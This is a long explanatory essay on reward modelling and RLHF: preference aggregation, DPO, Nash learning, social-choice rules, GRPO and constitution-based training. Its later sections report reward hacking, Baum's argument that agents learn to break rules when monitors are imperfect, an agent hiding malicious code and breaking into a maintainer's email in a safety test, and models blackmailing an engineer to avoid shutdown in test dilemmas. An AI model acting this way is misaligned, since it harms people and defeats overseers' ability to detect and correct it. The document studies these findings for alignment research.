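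*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. Under this rule, a candidate gets one point on each ballot for every rival ranked below it. The proof uses the same fact as the circular example, that at the best fit each answer's predicted average win rate against its rivals equals its actual average win rate. An answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted average win rate, so the scores and the Borda count must rank the answers in the same order. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

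Borda's rule is defensible here because nobody ranks the balanced answer last, and many people would call it the fair compromise. Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favouring broad acceptability over strong support from a narrower majority. Critics complain that it therefore favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

The result also depends on seemingly technical decisions, which is harder to defend. If the team draws both answers in each pair at random from a pool, the balanced answer comes first only when gentle answers make up more than a fifth of the pool. Language models tend to produce many near-copies of the same answer, so that share may reflect the model's tendencies more than anyone's preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but somebody then has to decide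 how similar two answers must be to count as close. Teams also commonly replace the raters' individual choices with the majority's choice before fitting. In this example, that puts the blunt answer first, because a majority prefers it to each of the other two.

Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose the 60% who like the blunt answer claim to prefer the gentle answer to the balanced one. The balanced answer's average falls from 70% to 40%, the gentle answer's rises to 50%, and the blunt answer wins with 60%.

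Real reward models are further limited because they must score answers that nobody has rated. They apply the same learned parameters to every answer, so changing one score changes others. For reward models that add up weighted features, Halpern and colleagues report a proof that the best-fitting model can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second, because this improves its predictions for other pairs. The proof doesn't show how often this happens.

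### How much people care

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater is. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. The reward model learns to score information about the grants low, and the chatbot stops offering it to the students who need it most.

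Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of satisfaction from reading about the grants and 20% gain 20 units. On average, users gain 3.2 units, but four out of five comparisons favour the answer that omits the grants. If raters instead scored each answer on a common scale, the answer that mentions the grants would have the higher average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone, even from an unlimited number of them. They also find that if hidden context makes scores vary by the same pattern for every answer, the fitted ranking usually matches the ranking by average satisfaction.

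Averaging can favor whoever has the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn against. The numbers are also comparable between people only if a unit means the same to everyone, and this was already a problem with the two versions of Bob.

Asking each rater for more than one comparison would help. With only one per person, a population that doesn't care which of two answers it gets looks exactly like one that is evenly split between passionate supporters of each. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of rater in the population, under certain assumptions about how preferences depend on an answer's features. The team training the model could then optimize for the average, for the worst-off group or for some other measure of welfare.

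### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. One version learns an average and a spread, and another learns the probability of each of several possible scores. The blunt answer about the business plan should have a wide spread because some raters love it and others hate it.

They tested the method on a public dataset from Anthropic. Half of its comparisons record which answer was more helpful and honest, and the other half record which was less harmful, but the reward models get no label showing which question the rater was answering. They then gave the reward models pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into producing something harmful.

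| Reward model | Scored the harmful answer higher | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Probabilities of several scores, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, ranked by the low end of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking answers by a score near the bottom of their range, which penalizes answers that one group of raters would have condemned. Learning a distribution did not reduce the problem on its own. The method also detected the mixture without being given that information. In the version that learns an average and a spread for each answer, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

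A distribution therefore preserves evidence of disagreement that a single score loses. But the team still has to reduce the distribution to one number before training the chatbot. Using the low end makes sense for harmful content, where caution has little downside. For the business plan, using the low end would penalize the blunt answer just because some people dislike it.

### Direct preference optimization

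Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive their method, which needs no separate reward model, from the last step of RLHF. Let x be the prompt, y an answer, π(y|x) the probability that the trained model gives that answer, and π_ref(y|x) the probability that the original model gave it. RLHF looks for the policy π that maximizes the average of

r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

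where β now sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. The best policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Any language model trained from a given starting point has an implicit reward. This reward is the sum of two terms, one that we can calculate from how much more or less likely each answer has become, and one that is hard to compute but depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so the second term cancels out. Rafailov and colleagues put the remaining expression into the usual loss and adjust the language model directly.

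Suppose β is 0.5 and the original model gives the blunt answer half as often as the gentle one. After training, it gives the blunt answer 3.7 times as often as the gentle one. The ratio has grown by a factor of 7.4, so the implicit score gap is 0.5 × log 7.4, or about 1. That gap corresponds to raters choosing the blunt answer 73% of the time.

In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, the method matched or outperformed standard RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarizing and holding short dialogues, and it was much simpler to run. But it still assumes that one score explains everybody's choices. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the implicit reward can represent every reward function that the Bradley–Terry model can distinguish, so the results about cycles and Borda counts still apply. If preferences run in a circle as above, the best fit leaves the relative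 probabilities of A, B and C unchanged. With the 60% and 40% groups, the balanced answer gets the largest boost. The team also has no separate reward model to test when something goes wrong, which Leike and colleagues saw as one of the benefits of having one.

### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single score with a preference model that takes two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer the first. The model can represent A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, each 70% of the time, because it doesn't have to place the answers on a scale. At least in the ideal case, its estimate for one pair also doesn't depend on which other answers the raters saw.

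Without a score to maximize, training needs another goal. Munos and colleagues look for a policy whose answers people would prefer at least half the time over those of any other policy. This is a Nash equilibrium, which in game theory means that no player can do better by changing strategy alone. In the circular example, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time. If it gave A more often than that, another policy could beat it by giving C.

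Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy reflects the diversity of people's preferences better than a policy that maximizes a fitted score. They describe three groups of nearly equal size whose combined preferences among three answers form a cycle. The policy that maximizes a fitted score gives the same answer every time, and a tiny change in the size of one group can switch it to a different answer. The Nash policy mixes all three answers, and the same change shifts their proportions only slightly.

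Nash learning can be harsher on minorities than RLHF when there is no cycle. Borda's rule chose the compromise among the answers about the business plan, but the blunt answer beats each of the others by 60% to 40%. Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, the Nash policy would therefore always give the blunt answer, which 40% of people like least. A majority of 51% would produce the same result.

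Halpern and colleagues report a theoretical argument for Nash learning. Suppose each rater has a private reward between 0 and 1 for every answer and chooses between answers as the Bradley–Terry model describes. A method's shortfall is the ratio of the highest possible average reward to the average reward it achieves. When raters are very reliable, the worst-case shortfall for a fitted score is at least about twice that for Nash learning. No method that gets a single comparison from each rater has a better worst case than Nash learning.

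The experimental evidence is more limited. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarize text and had a large language model judge the summaries. The judge preferred their best Nash model to an RLHF model 60% of the time, but other versions lost to the RLHF model, one of them 72% of the time. They caution that the comparison isn't fair because the two approaches rely on different learned models, and present it as a demonstration that the method works in practice.

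### What people ask of AI systems

How much the choice of method matters depends on how much people disagree. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyzed answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries who had been asked to write two to five sentences telling an AI model how to behave. The answers came from PRISM, an existing dataset about people's feedback on language models. One researcher coded every answer using a list of values, and a second independently coded a tenth of the answers.

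Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of respondents. Friendliness and care followed at 23%, then usefulness and politeness at 22% each, and protection from harm at 21%. People who asked for truth meant different things by it. Some wanted expert consensus or cited sources, others wanted every side of a question, and a few wanted facts they thought political correctness suppressed.

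On some questions, people wanted opposite things. Of the 15% who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% were in favour, 33% were against and the rest had mixed views. Of the 11% who mentioned guardrails, 65% wanted them and 23% objected. A single score cannot satisfy both sides, and the fitted model contains no record of which people it fails to satisfy.

The percentages are rough. The two researchers agreed only moderately on how to code the answers (a kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers writing whatever first came to mind, so the 51% who didn't mention truth may have taken it for granted.

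Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that RLHF fails to capture what people want, but they analysed stated wishes and did not train or test a reward model. People often wanted one behaviour by default and another on request, and the paper says comparisons between two answers can't capture this. That example is weaker than it looks, because a reward model's input includes the prompt. The model can therefore learn that swearing is fine when the user has asked for it. It can't learn that two people who send the same prompt want different answers unless it has information about them.

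They also read 50 of the conversations in the dataset. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they illustrate how people who value truth can supply comparisons that reward falsehood.

Companies have found more agreement when they ask about written principles. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the views of more than 1,000 people surveyed worldwide largely matched the company's Model Spec, and that the company changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. The two findings are compatible because people can endorse a principle of truthfulness and still disagree about what it requires.

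### Choosing the voting rule deliberately

If fitting a reward model amounts to holding an election, developers could choose the voting rule. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) propose using social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into a collective decision. They illustrate why the choice of rule matters with an example of 23 voters and three options.

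| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

These same votes produce a different winner under each of three rules. Borda's rule gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so C wins. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first choices, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the rule ignores the narrowest majority, A's over B, and B wins.

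No rule for combining rankings avoids every objection. Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that any rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking, and respects unanimous preferences, must have at least one of two defects. Either it makes one person a dictator, or it lets the collective ranking of two options depend on how people rank a third. Borda's rule has the second defect, which is why the gentle answer could determine which of the other two came out ahead.

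Conitzer and colleagues suggest adding an explicit step for combining preferences. Instead of one rater per prompt, a jury could rank the answers, and a voting rule would merge the rankings before the team fits the reward model. Or the team could train a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, use it to simulate ratings from a representative sample of the population, and combine those. The team could then choose a rule that suits its purpose, such as taking the median to limit the effect of exaggerated ratings. If two people rate an answer 6 and a third thinks it deserves a 3, the third can pull the average down from 5 to 4 by reporting a 0. The median stays at 6 either way, so the third person gains nothing by exaggerating.

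These methods need information that developers often don't collect. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that even maximizing the average reward across different types of people can require knowing which rater made which comparison. Social choice theory also doesn't determine which rule is right. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that each rule builds in a different moral priority, such as counting everyone equally or protecting whoever would be worst off.

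A company that sells one product may need a single policy, even though some people will lose out, but groups with different preferences can sometimes use separate systems. Conitzer and colleagues compare the problem to a group choosing a restaurant, which can split up if people disagree. They acknowledge that a national government adopting a single system for all its citizens can't do the same. Separate systems could also divide people or conflict with each other.

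But a single policy doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. Halpern and colleagues list several alternatives: a system can present a range of views, match its answer to the user's stated preferences, or vary its answers at random to reflect the population. Random variation achieves less than it seems to, because each user sees only a particular response, not the overall pattern, as *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) observes. If the assistant gave the blunt answer 60% of the time and the balanced one 40%, it would exactly match the proportions of the raters' first choices, but 24% of users would still get the answer they like least. Matching answers to individual users avoids this but risks telling people only what they already think.

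When the assistant knows nothing about the user, the team needs some rule for choosing what the assistant should say. Any voting rule would meet that need, so this is no reason to prefer the one that fitting a Bradley–Terry model produces.

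## What the training algorithm needs from a reward

However the team combines its raters' judgments, it must end up with a number for each answer, because reinforcement learning can't run without one. But a single training step requires much less than a numerical representation of human values.

### What one update does with a reward

Developers mostly train chatbots with policy-gradient methods. The language model writes an answer y to a prompt x, and a person or a program gives the answer a reward r. The algorithm works out how to adjust the model's parameters to make that answer more likely, then moves them in that direction by an amount proportional to r:

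change in parameters = α × r × ∇ log π(y|x).

Here α (alpha) is the step size, and ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction that makes the answer more likely.

Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and can give only the blunt answer about the business plan or the gentle one. It gives the blunt answer with probability 1 / (1 + e^−w), which is 50% when w = 0. The direction is then 0.5 for the blunt answer and −0.5 for the gentle one. If α is 0.4 and the model gets a reward of 1 for giving the blunt answer, w rises by 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the blunt answer's probability rises to 55%. A reward of 5 would raise it to 73%, a reward of 0 would leave it at 50%, and a reward of −1 would lower it to 45%.

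If p is the current probability of the blunt answer, the average change over both possible answers is

α × p(1 − p) × (r(blunt) − r(gentle)).

On average, only the difference between the two rewards affects the training steps. Adding 100 to both would make individual steps huge and training erratic, but it wouldn't change the steps' average direction.

The training algorithm uses the reward only as a multiplier on its updates to the model. It doesn't need a formula for the reward, or information about how the reward would have changed if the answer had been different. A rater, a software test or a pair of dice can supply the number, and the algorithm runs the same way whether or not that number measures human values. With dice, the updates cancel out on average and the model learns nothing useful.

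### When 1 and 10 are the same reward

Many developers now use a variant called group relative policy optimization, which discards even more of the information in the reward. The model writes several answers to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and uses the result as the multiplier.

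| Rewards for four answers | Average | Standard deviation | Multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |
| 10, 0, 0, 10 | 5 | 5 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |
| 1, 0.99, 0.99, 1 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |
| 10, 0, 0, 1 | 2.75 | 4.21 | 1.72, −0.65, −0.65, −0.42 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | No update |

The top three rows give the same update, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the fourth row, a reward of 1 makes an answer less likely, although the same reward makes an answer more likely in the first row.

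The spacing of rewards within a group still matters, but the algorithm can't compare distances between prompts. Suppose the team gives 10 points for warning a user about a ruinous plan and 0.1 points for a well-placed comma. If half the answers in each group earn the points, the algorithm reinforces both behaviours equally. This loses the relative distances that the numbers on the traveller's scale for Cardiff and Bangkok were meant to record.

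Normalizing also changes what the training favours overall. When an answer can only pass or fail, the standard deviation is smallest for prompts where nearly every answer gets the same grade, so dividing by it gives those prompts extra weight. With large groups, raising the pass rate on one prompt from 1% to 2% counts about four times as much as raising it on another from 50% to 51%. That ratio probably doesn't reflect anyone's view of what matters. Some developers skip the division, so the size of the reward affects training again.

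### Turner's argument that reward is not the goal

The idea that a trained agent pursues reward rests on convergence theorems, which prove that certain algorithms will eventually find the policy with the highest expected return. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that these theorems have little bearing on real systems because they assume that the agent explores thoroughly. If they applied to people, we would sooner or later travel to the other side of the world for an extremely rewarding drug. An agent that tried everything at least once would soon destroy itself, so capable agents won't explore that way.

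Turner claims that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to care mainly about reward. He also claims that a reward strengthens some patterns of computation in the network and weakens others, and that it isn't a kind of utility because it doesn't express how good an outcome is.

His main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to that result, such as recognizing trash and picking it up. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand what the button does. It could seize the button and press it all day, but nothing in its training has given it a reason to. If it cares about clearing up trash, it has a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to press buttons and leave the trash lying around.

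Turner doesn't rule out agents that care about reward. He thinks some people do, and expects it to be a weaker, secondary motive in AI systems. In 2023 he added a note that the essay is about policy-gradient methods. He also says he had not analysed training that starts from a language model. This is a large gap, because the robot began with no thoughts about reward for the button to strengthen, whereas a language model has been trained on text about raters, exams and reinforcement learning before its first reward, and its reasoning may well include what a grader is likely to check.

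His claim about what rewards mean is stronger than his claim about motives. The update formula directly supports the claim about rewards, whatever goals the trained system ends up with.

### Does training select for reward-seekers anyway?

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, argued in a comment on Turner's essay that a system that understands the world well will tend to get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to do the task. He concluded that training will tend to select the reward-seeking policy.

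Turner had anticipated this. Evolution selected our ancestors for spreading their genes, but we don't spend our lives trying to spread ours. Selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training can't distinguish wanting reward from wanting to reach the goal or liking red things. Christiano considers people weak evidence either way, because much besides a search for reward seems to shape what they want.

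The main question is whether any behaviour other than the intended one always earns the reward. Suppose raters reward the true answer 95% of the time and a pleasing falsehood the other 5%. An assistant that always tells the truth earns an average reward of 0.95, while one that predicts which answer the rater will like, and gives it, averages 1. Lukas Finnveden argued in the same discussion that, under human feedback, a system can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the rater will score highest. If raters never made mistakes, both assistants would average 1 and training would not favour either.

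The researcher Steven Byrnes answered that a slightly higher reward needn't determine which policy training produces. Training methods often include penalties that favour some policies over others regardless of reward. An agent that already cares about its task may also avoid experiences that would change what it cares about. Both replies are plausible, but they become less reassuring as training gets longer and graders' mistakes get easier to find.

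Others thought Turner was arguing for a point that was already widely accepted. Richard Ngo wrote that fewer people were making the mistake than Turner supposed. Chris van Merwijk wrote that the main point was already in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper he had co-written. Turner disagreed, saying that researchers who accept the point still reason as if reward were the agent's objective.

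### Gaming the score without wanting it

A system can learn to exploit a reward without caring about it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early example, in which an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles hitting the same targets for points and never finished the race. The training updates strengthened this behavior because it earned points.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, applies the same logic to AI agents that carry out long tasks. The agent gets a positive reward for completing its mission and a negative one if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Training favours breaking the rule whenever

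reward for the mission × extra chance of success > penalty × chance of detection.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for completing its mission and a penalty of 20 if a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Breaking the rule raises its chance of success from 40% to 90%, which adds 5 to its expected reward. If the monitor catches one violation in five, the expected penalty is 4, so the agent does better by breaking the rule. Raising the penalty to 30 would make the expected penalty 6 and remove the incentive. But if the agent then learns to halve its chance of getting caught, the expected penalty falls to 3 and the incentive returns. This is why Baum warns that more training can make an agent less safe. Under these incentives, training favours agents that treat safety rules as obstacles rather than as information about what people want.

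Baum thinks separate alignment training may not correct this. An agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart could learn to respect the rules in one and circumvent them in the other. The argument concerns incentives and doesn't measure how often agents behave this way. How strong it is depends on the developer's actual numbers, and it doesn't apply to tasks where breaking rules doesn't help.

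Christiano has become much more alarmed since his exchange with Turner. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that he told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he put the risk at roughly 50% if development continues as fast as possible. Part of the worry is that training rewards systems for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

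In a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainers got in its way, it hid what it had done, created a fake user to vouch for the code, and broke into a maintainer's email. The incident is good evidence that a trained agent can treat people as obstacles, but it tells us little about the agent's motives, because an agent that cared only about the challenge might have done the same.

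Such behaviour now also occurs outside tests. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. His team at Anthropic now spends much of its time investigating the causes. Christiano says in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for, which is making tests harder to trust. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects better graders and fixes for exploitable rewards to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

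### Reward design as a subject of its own

If rewards are tools for shaping a system, developers should choose them for their effects, and they often do, though without much theory. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* explains that the true measure of a task is often 1 for success and 0 for failure, which gives an algorithm little to learn from. An agent that fails every early attempt gets only zeros and no update. Experts therefore invent rewards for partial progress and adjust them until training works.

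Unlike potential shaping, these improvised rewards can change which policy is best. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applied eight sanity checks to the rewards in published research on self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. Such flaws are easy to introduce. Suppose a designer sets the penalty for a crash at 100 points because that seems large, and gives the car 1 point per kilometre driven and nothing for staying parked. Driving then earns more than staying parked even if the car crashes every 101 kilometres.

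In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes argues that choosing rewards deserves its own research field. He belongs to a minority who expect AI to return to agents that learn mainly by reinforcement, like the game-playing systems of the 2010s, and he wants to know which rewards would keep such agents from becoming ruthless. He mainly worries that if a reward depends only on what observers notice, a penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, so an agent could learn either not to lie or not to get caught.

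Byrnes thinks better reward functions must exist because people seem to have one. Someone can feel ashamed of a lie that nobody will discover. On his account, the brain's rewards for social behaviour depend partly on what a person is thinking, not just on what others see. But he distinguishes the reward from the motive it produces. Many people, for example, refuse an addictive drug because they would find it rewarding.

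In reply to comments on the same post, he counts curiosity, reward shaping and inverse reinforcement learning as parts of the field. The field is broad but has produced few results so far. The human example is only partly reassuring, since many people lie when they expect to get away with it. But the question matters even if his forecast about the direction of AI is wrong, because developers already train language models by reinforcement on a large and growing range of tasks.

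### Writing aims in words and scoring them

Developers increasingly write down how they want their models to behave. Anthropic has a constitution that describes how Claude should act and why, and OpenAI has its Model Spec. For a particular task, developers can write a rubric, which is a list of things a good answer should do. A language model then scores answers against the rubric.

For the business plan, the team might write three items.

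| Rubric item | Points | Blunt answer | Gentle answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hopeful reader would notice the fatal flaw | 5 | Yes | No |
| Makes no false claims about the plan | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Recognizes the user's effort | 2 | No | Yes |
| **Total** | **10** | **8** | **5** |

If the items were worth 3, 2 and 5 points instead, the gentle answer would win by 7 to 5. The points therefore act as weights, which the team still has to choose. The team could avoid choosing them by giving the grader the whole constitution and asking for a mark out of ten, or for the better of two answers. But then nobody could inspect how the grader does the weighing.

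The number also leaves out the reasons for it. A rude answer that names the flaw but invents a statistic scores 5, the same as the gentle one, so the update can't reflect that the gentle answer was misleading while the rude one was false and unkind. A pass-or-fail grade contains at most one bit of information, however long the text behind it. Many grades together can recover some of the lost information, because each applies to a particular answer and the pattern over thousands of prompts can reveal the principle. Ada and Ben, who gave the same rating for different reasons, disagreed as soon as someone asked them about a different case.

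Absolute rules are harder to preserve. Suppose the text forbids false claims altogether, and the team gives any answer that contains one a score of 0. A style of answering that makes a false claim 1% of the time and otherwise earns 10 averages 9.9, while a style that never makes one and always earns 9 averages 9. The reward therefore favours the style that sometimes breaks the rule. A large enough penalty would reverse this result, but the reward would still favour a higher-scoring style that made false claims rarely enough.

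Anthropic's researchers regard the step from text to score as unsolved. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) list keeping rewards consistent with the constitution among the things alignment still needs. They ran into the problem when selecting examples of good behaviour. Using a preference model's scores gave worse results than having a language model apply a written instruction. They think the scores were a poor measure of what was appropriate in those situations.

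### Training on reasons and documents

Kutasov and colleagues investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes behaved terribly in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, and it can blackmail him. The researchers concluded that safety training hadn't taught the models how to behave when they could act on their own with tools, because it consisted mostly of ordinary chats.

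They tried several ways to fill the gap, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4, and measured how often the model misbehaved in three tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Amounts of training data are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas | About 30 million | 15% |
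| The same kind of examples, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

A simple reward could not have produced the difference between 15% and 3%. In both sets of examples, the assistant always refused to misbehave. Training on selected examples amounts to a policy-gradient step in which every example kept has a reward of 1 and every example discarded has a reward of 0. The two sets therefore gave the same decisions the same rewards and differed only in their text. The researchers got the better examples by giving Claude instructions about honesty, transparency and respect for rules while it wrote, then removing those instructions before training.

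Training on advice conversations worked with a small fraction of the data, even though they looked much less like the tests. In each one, a user described an ethical dilemma and the assistant helped them think it through. Before training, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution more closely. Without this rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, so the quality of the reasoning mattered far more than the format.

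The kinds of training also differed in how well their effects carried over to other situations. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour there but not in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it hides a problem without solving it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The model trained on advice did best overall in the audits.

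In another experiment, without scoring or demonstrating any behaviour, the researchers trained a model to predict documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters, much as language models learn from books and websites. Training on a large collection of both cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Models also learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from chats containing the same information. The improvement persisted when the researchers then trained models by reinforcement to avoid harm.

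These results come from one company, on a limited set of tests and mostly with smaller, older models. Kutasov and colleagues say the methods don't replace good reinforcement learning, and they don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to exploit rewards in tasks that encourage it. They also found that a model could still describe Claude's values as different from its own after training on the documents, so it hadn't fully adopted those values.

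Lindsey was more pessimistic seven months later. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found one popular method that failed to generalize and others that did better, and success on some audits of older models doesn't guarantee success for newer models in longer and stranger tasks. Lindsey also notes that recent models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. That makes it harder to check whether a model that has learned to give good reasons is acting on them.

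### What survives of the reduction to a single number

If a reward is a training signal, the five axioms restrict less than they seemed to. The rewards must put the assistant's answers in order, but an answer can decline to rank the options it discusses. Suppose the team gives a reward of 1 when the assistant tells the woman choosing between law and music that neither career is better, and 0 when it names a winner. These rewards order the answers completely, but they train the assistant to leave the careers unranked. Likewise, a finite penalty for breaking a rule might produce an assistant that treats the rule as absolute or one that breaks it when the stakes are high enough, and we can't tell which from the size of the penalty.

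We also can't infer a system's values from its reward function. The proofs that slightly wrong values can lead to disaster assume a system that maximizes those values, so they apply to a trained system only to the extent that it does so. Even a perfect reward function wouldn't guarantee a good system, because an agent rewarded for reaching a goal might learn to look for red things instead if the goal was red during training.

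Trade-offs remain because unequal rewards for a blunt and a gentle answer to the same prompt push the model towards one of them, whether the rewards come from raters, a rubric or a constitution. Scoring mistakes also matter more as training improves. If a pleasing falsehood gets a slightly higher reward than the truth, a weak system may never learn this, but a strong one that tries many answers probably will.

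The rewards have to favour the answers that people would endorse on reflection over the other answers that the model gives during training. The team can do this without scoring every possible outcome. But the model also has to extend the pattern correctly to situations that nobody scored, which no set of rewards can guarantee.

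## Whether the framing came from theory or from the available algorithms

Many alignment researchers have tried to find a complete numerical account of human values, although training can work without one. They may have started from the theory that values are preferences, which a utility function can represent, and then looked for algorithms that fit it. Or they may have started with algorithms that could only maximize a number, and so come to see alignment as the problem of finding the right number to maximize.

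If theory came first, we would expect people to have described the goals of AI systems as utility functions before they had algorithms for training systems on them, and to have kept to the theory even where it made the engineering harder. If the algorithms came first, we would expect the founding papers to present the missing reward function as an obstacle to using reinforcement learning, and to say little about what values are. Their models would also contain simplifications that help the algorithm but that no theory of value requires.

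### From *The Port-Royal Logic* to revealed preference

The theory is much older than computers. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces it to *The Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which told readers to consider both the likelihood and the size of a good or an evil. Jeremy Bentham later argued that everything in life could be weighed in a "hedonic calculus". Ramsey gave these ideas their first quantitative form in an essay published in 1931, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem followed in the 1940s. Economists then treated people's choices as evidence of their preferences.

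Some economists doubted that this worked. Sen distinguished in 1973 between what a person chooses and what she considers better. Albert Hirschman pointed out in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences, like a smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes. A minority of economists concluded that preferences are too hard to measure, if they exist at all. Lambert and colleagues note that RLHF doesn't reflect this view. Its developers seem to have adopted the mathematics of preference without the arguments about it, which is mild evidence that they weren't working from the theory.

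Lambert and colleagues also say that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives designers a justification, in principle, for representing preferences as a function. But people can cite a theorem to justify a practice they adopted for other reasons. To find out whether the theory guided alignment research, we need to check what researchers wrote when they chose their models.

### Utility functions without reinforcement learning

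Early writing about the goals of very intelligent machines is the best evidence that theory came first. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) argued that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward. Since people don't have that goal, he expected such agents to act in ways that conflict with what people want. He proposed replacing reinforcement learners with "value learners", which would still maximize a utility function, but one they didn't know at first. The designers would specify what counts as evidence about that function, and the agent would learn from it.

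*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* makes the same distinction in a footnote. It defines an AI's goal system as a utility function that assigns value to states of affairs, and it explicitly excludes the reinforcement learning agents of its day, partly because they might seize control of their own reward signal. The paper discusses a design for future machines, so its choice of a utility function can't have come from the needs of an existing training method.

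Some of these researchers also already treated values and preferences as the same thing. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, begins with the difficulty of coding "values (or preferences)" into an agent. Soares, in *The Value Learning Problem*, asks how a system could learn what to value, then raises questions about systems that model their operators' preferences. The switch from "values" to "preferences" looks harmless in both papers, and no training algorithm required it.

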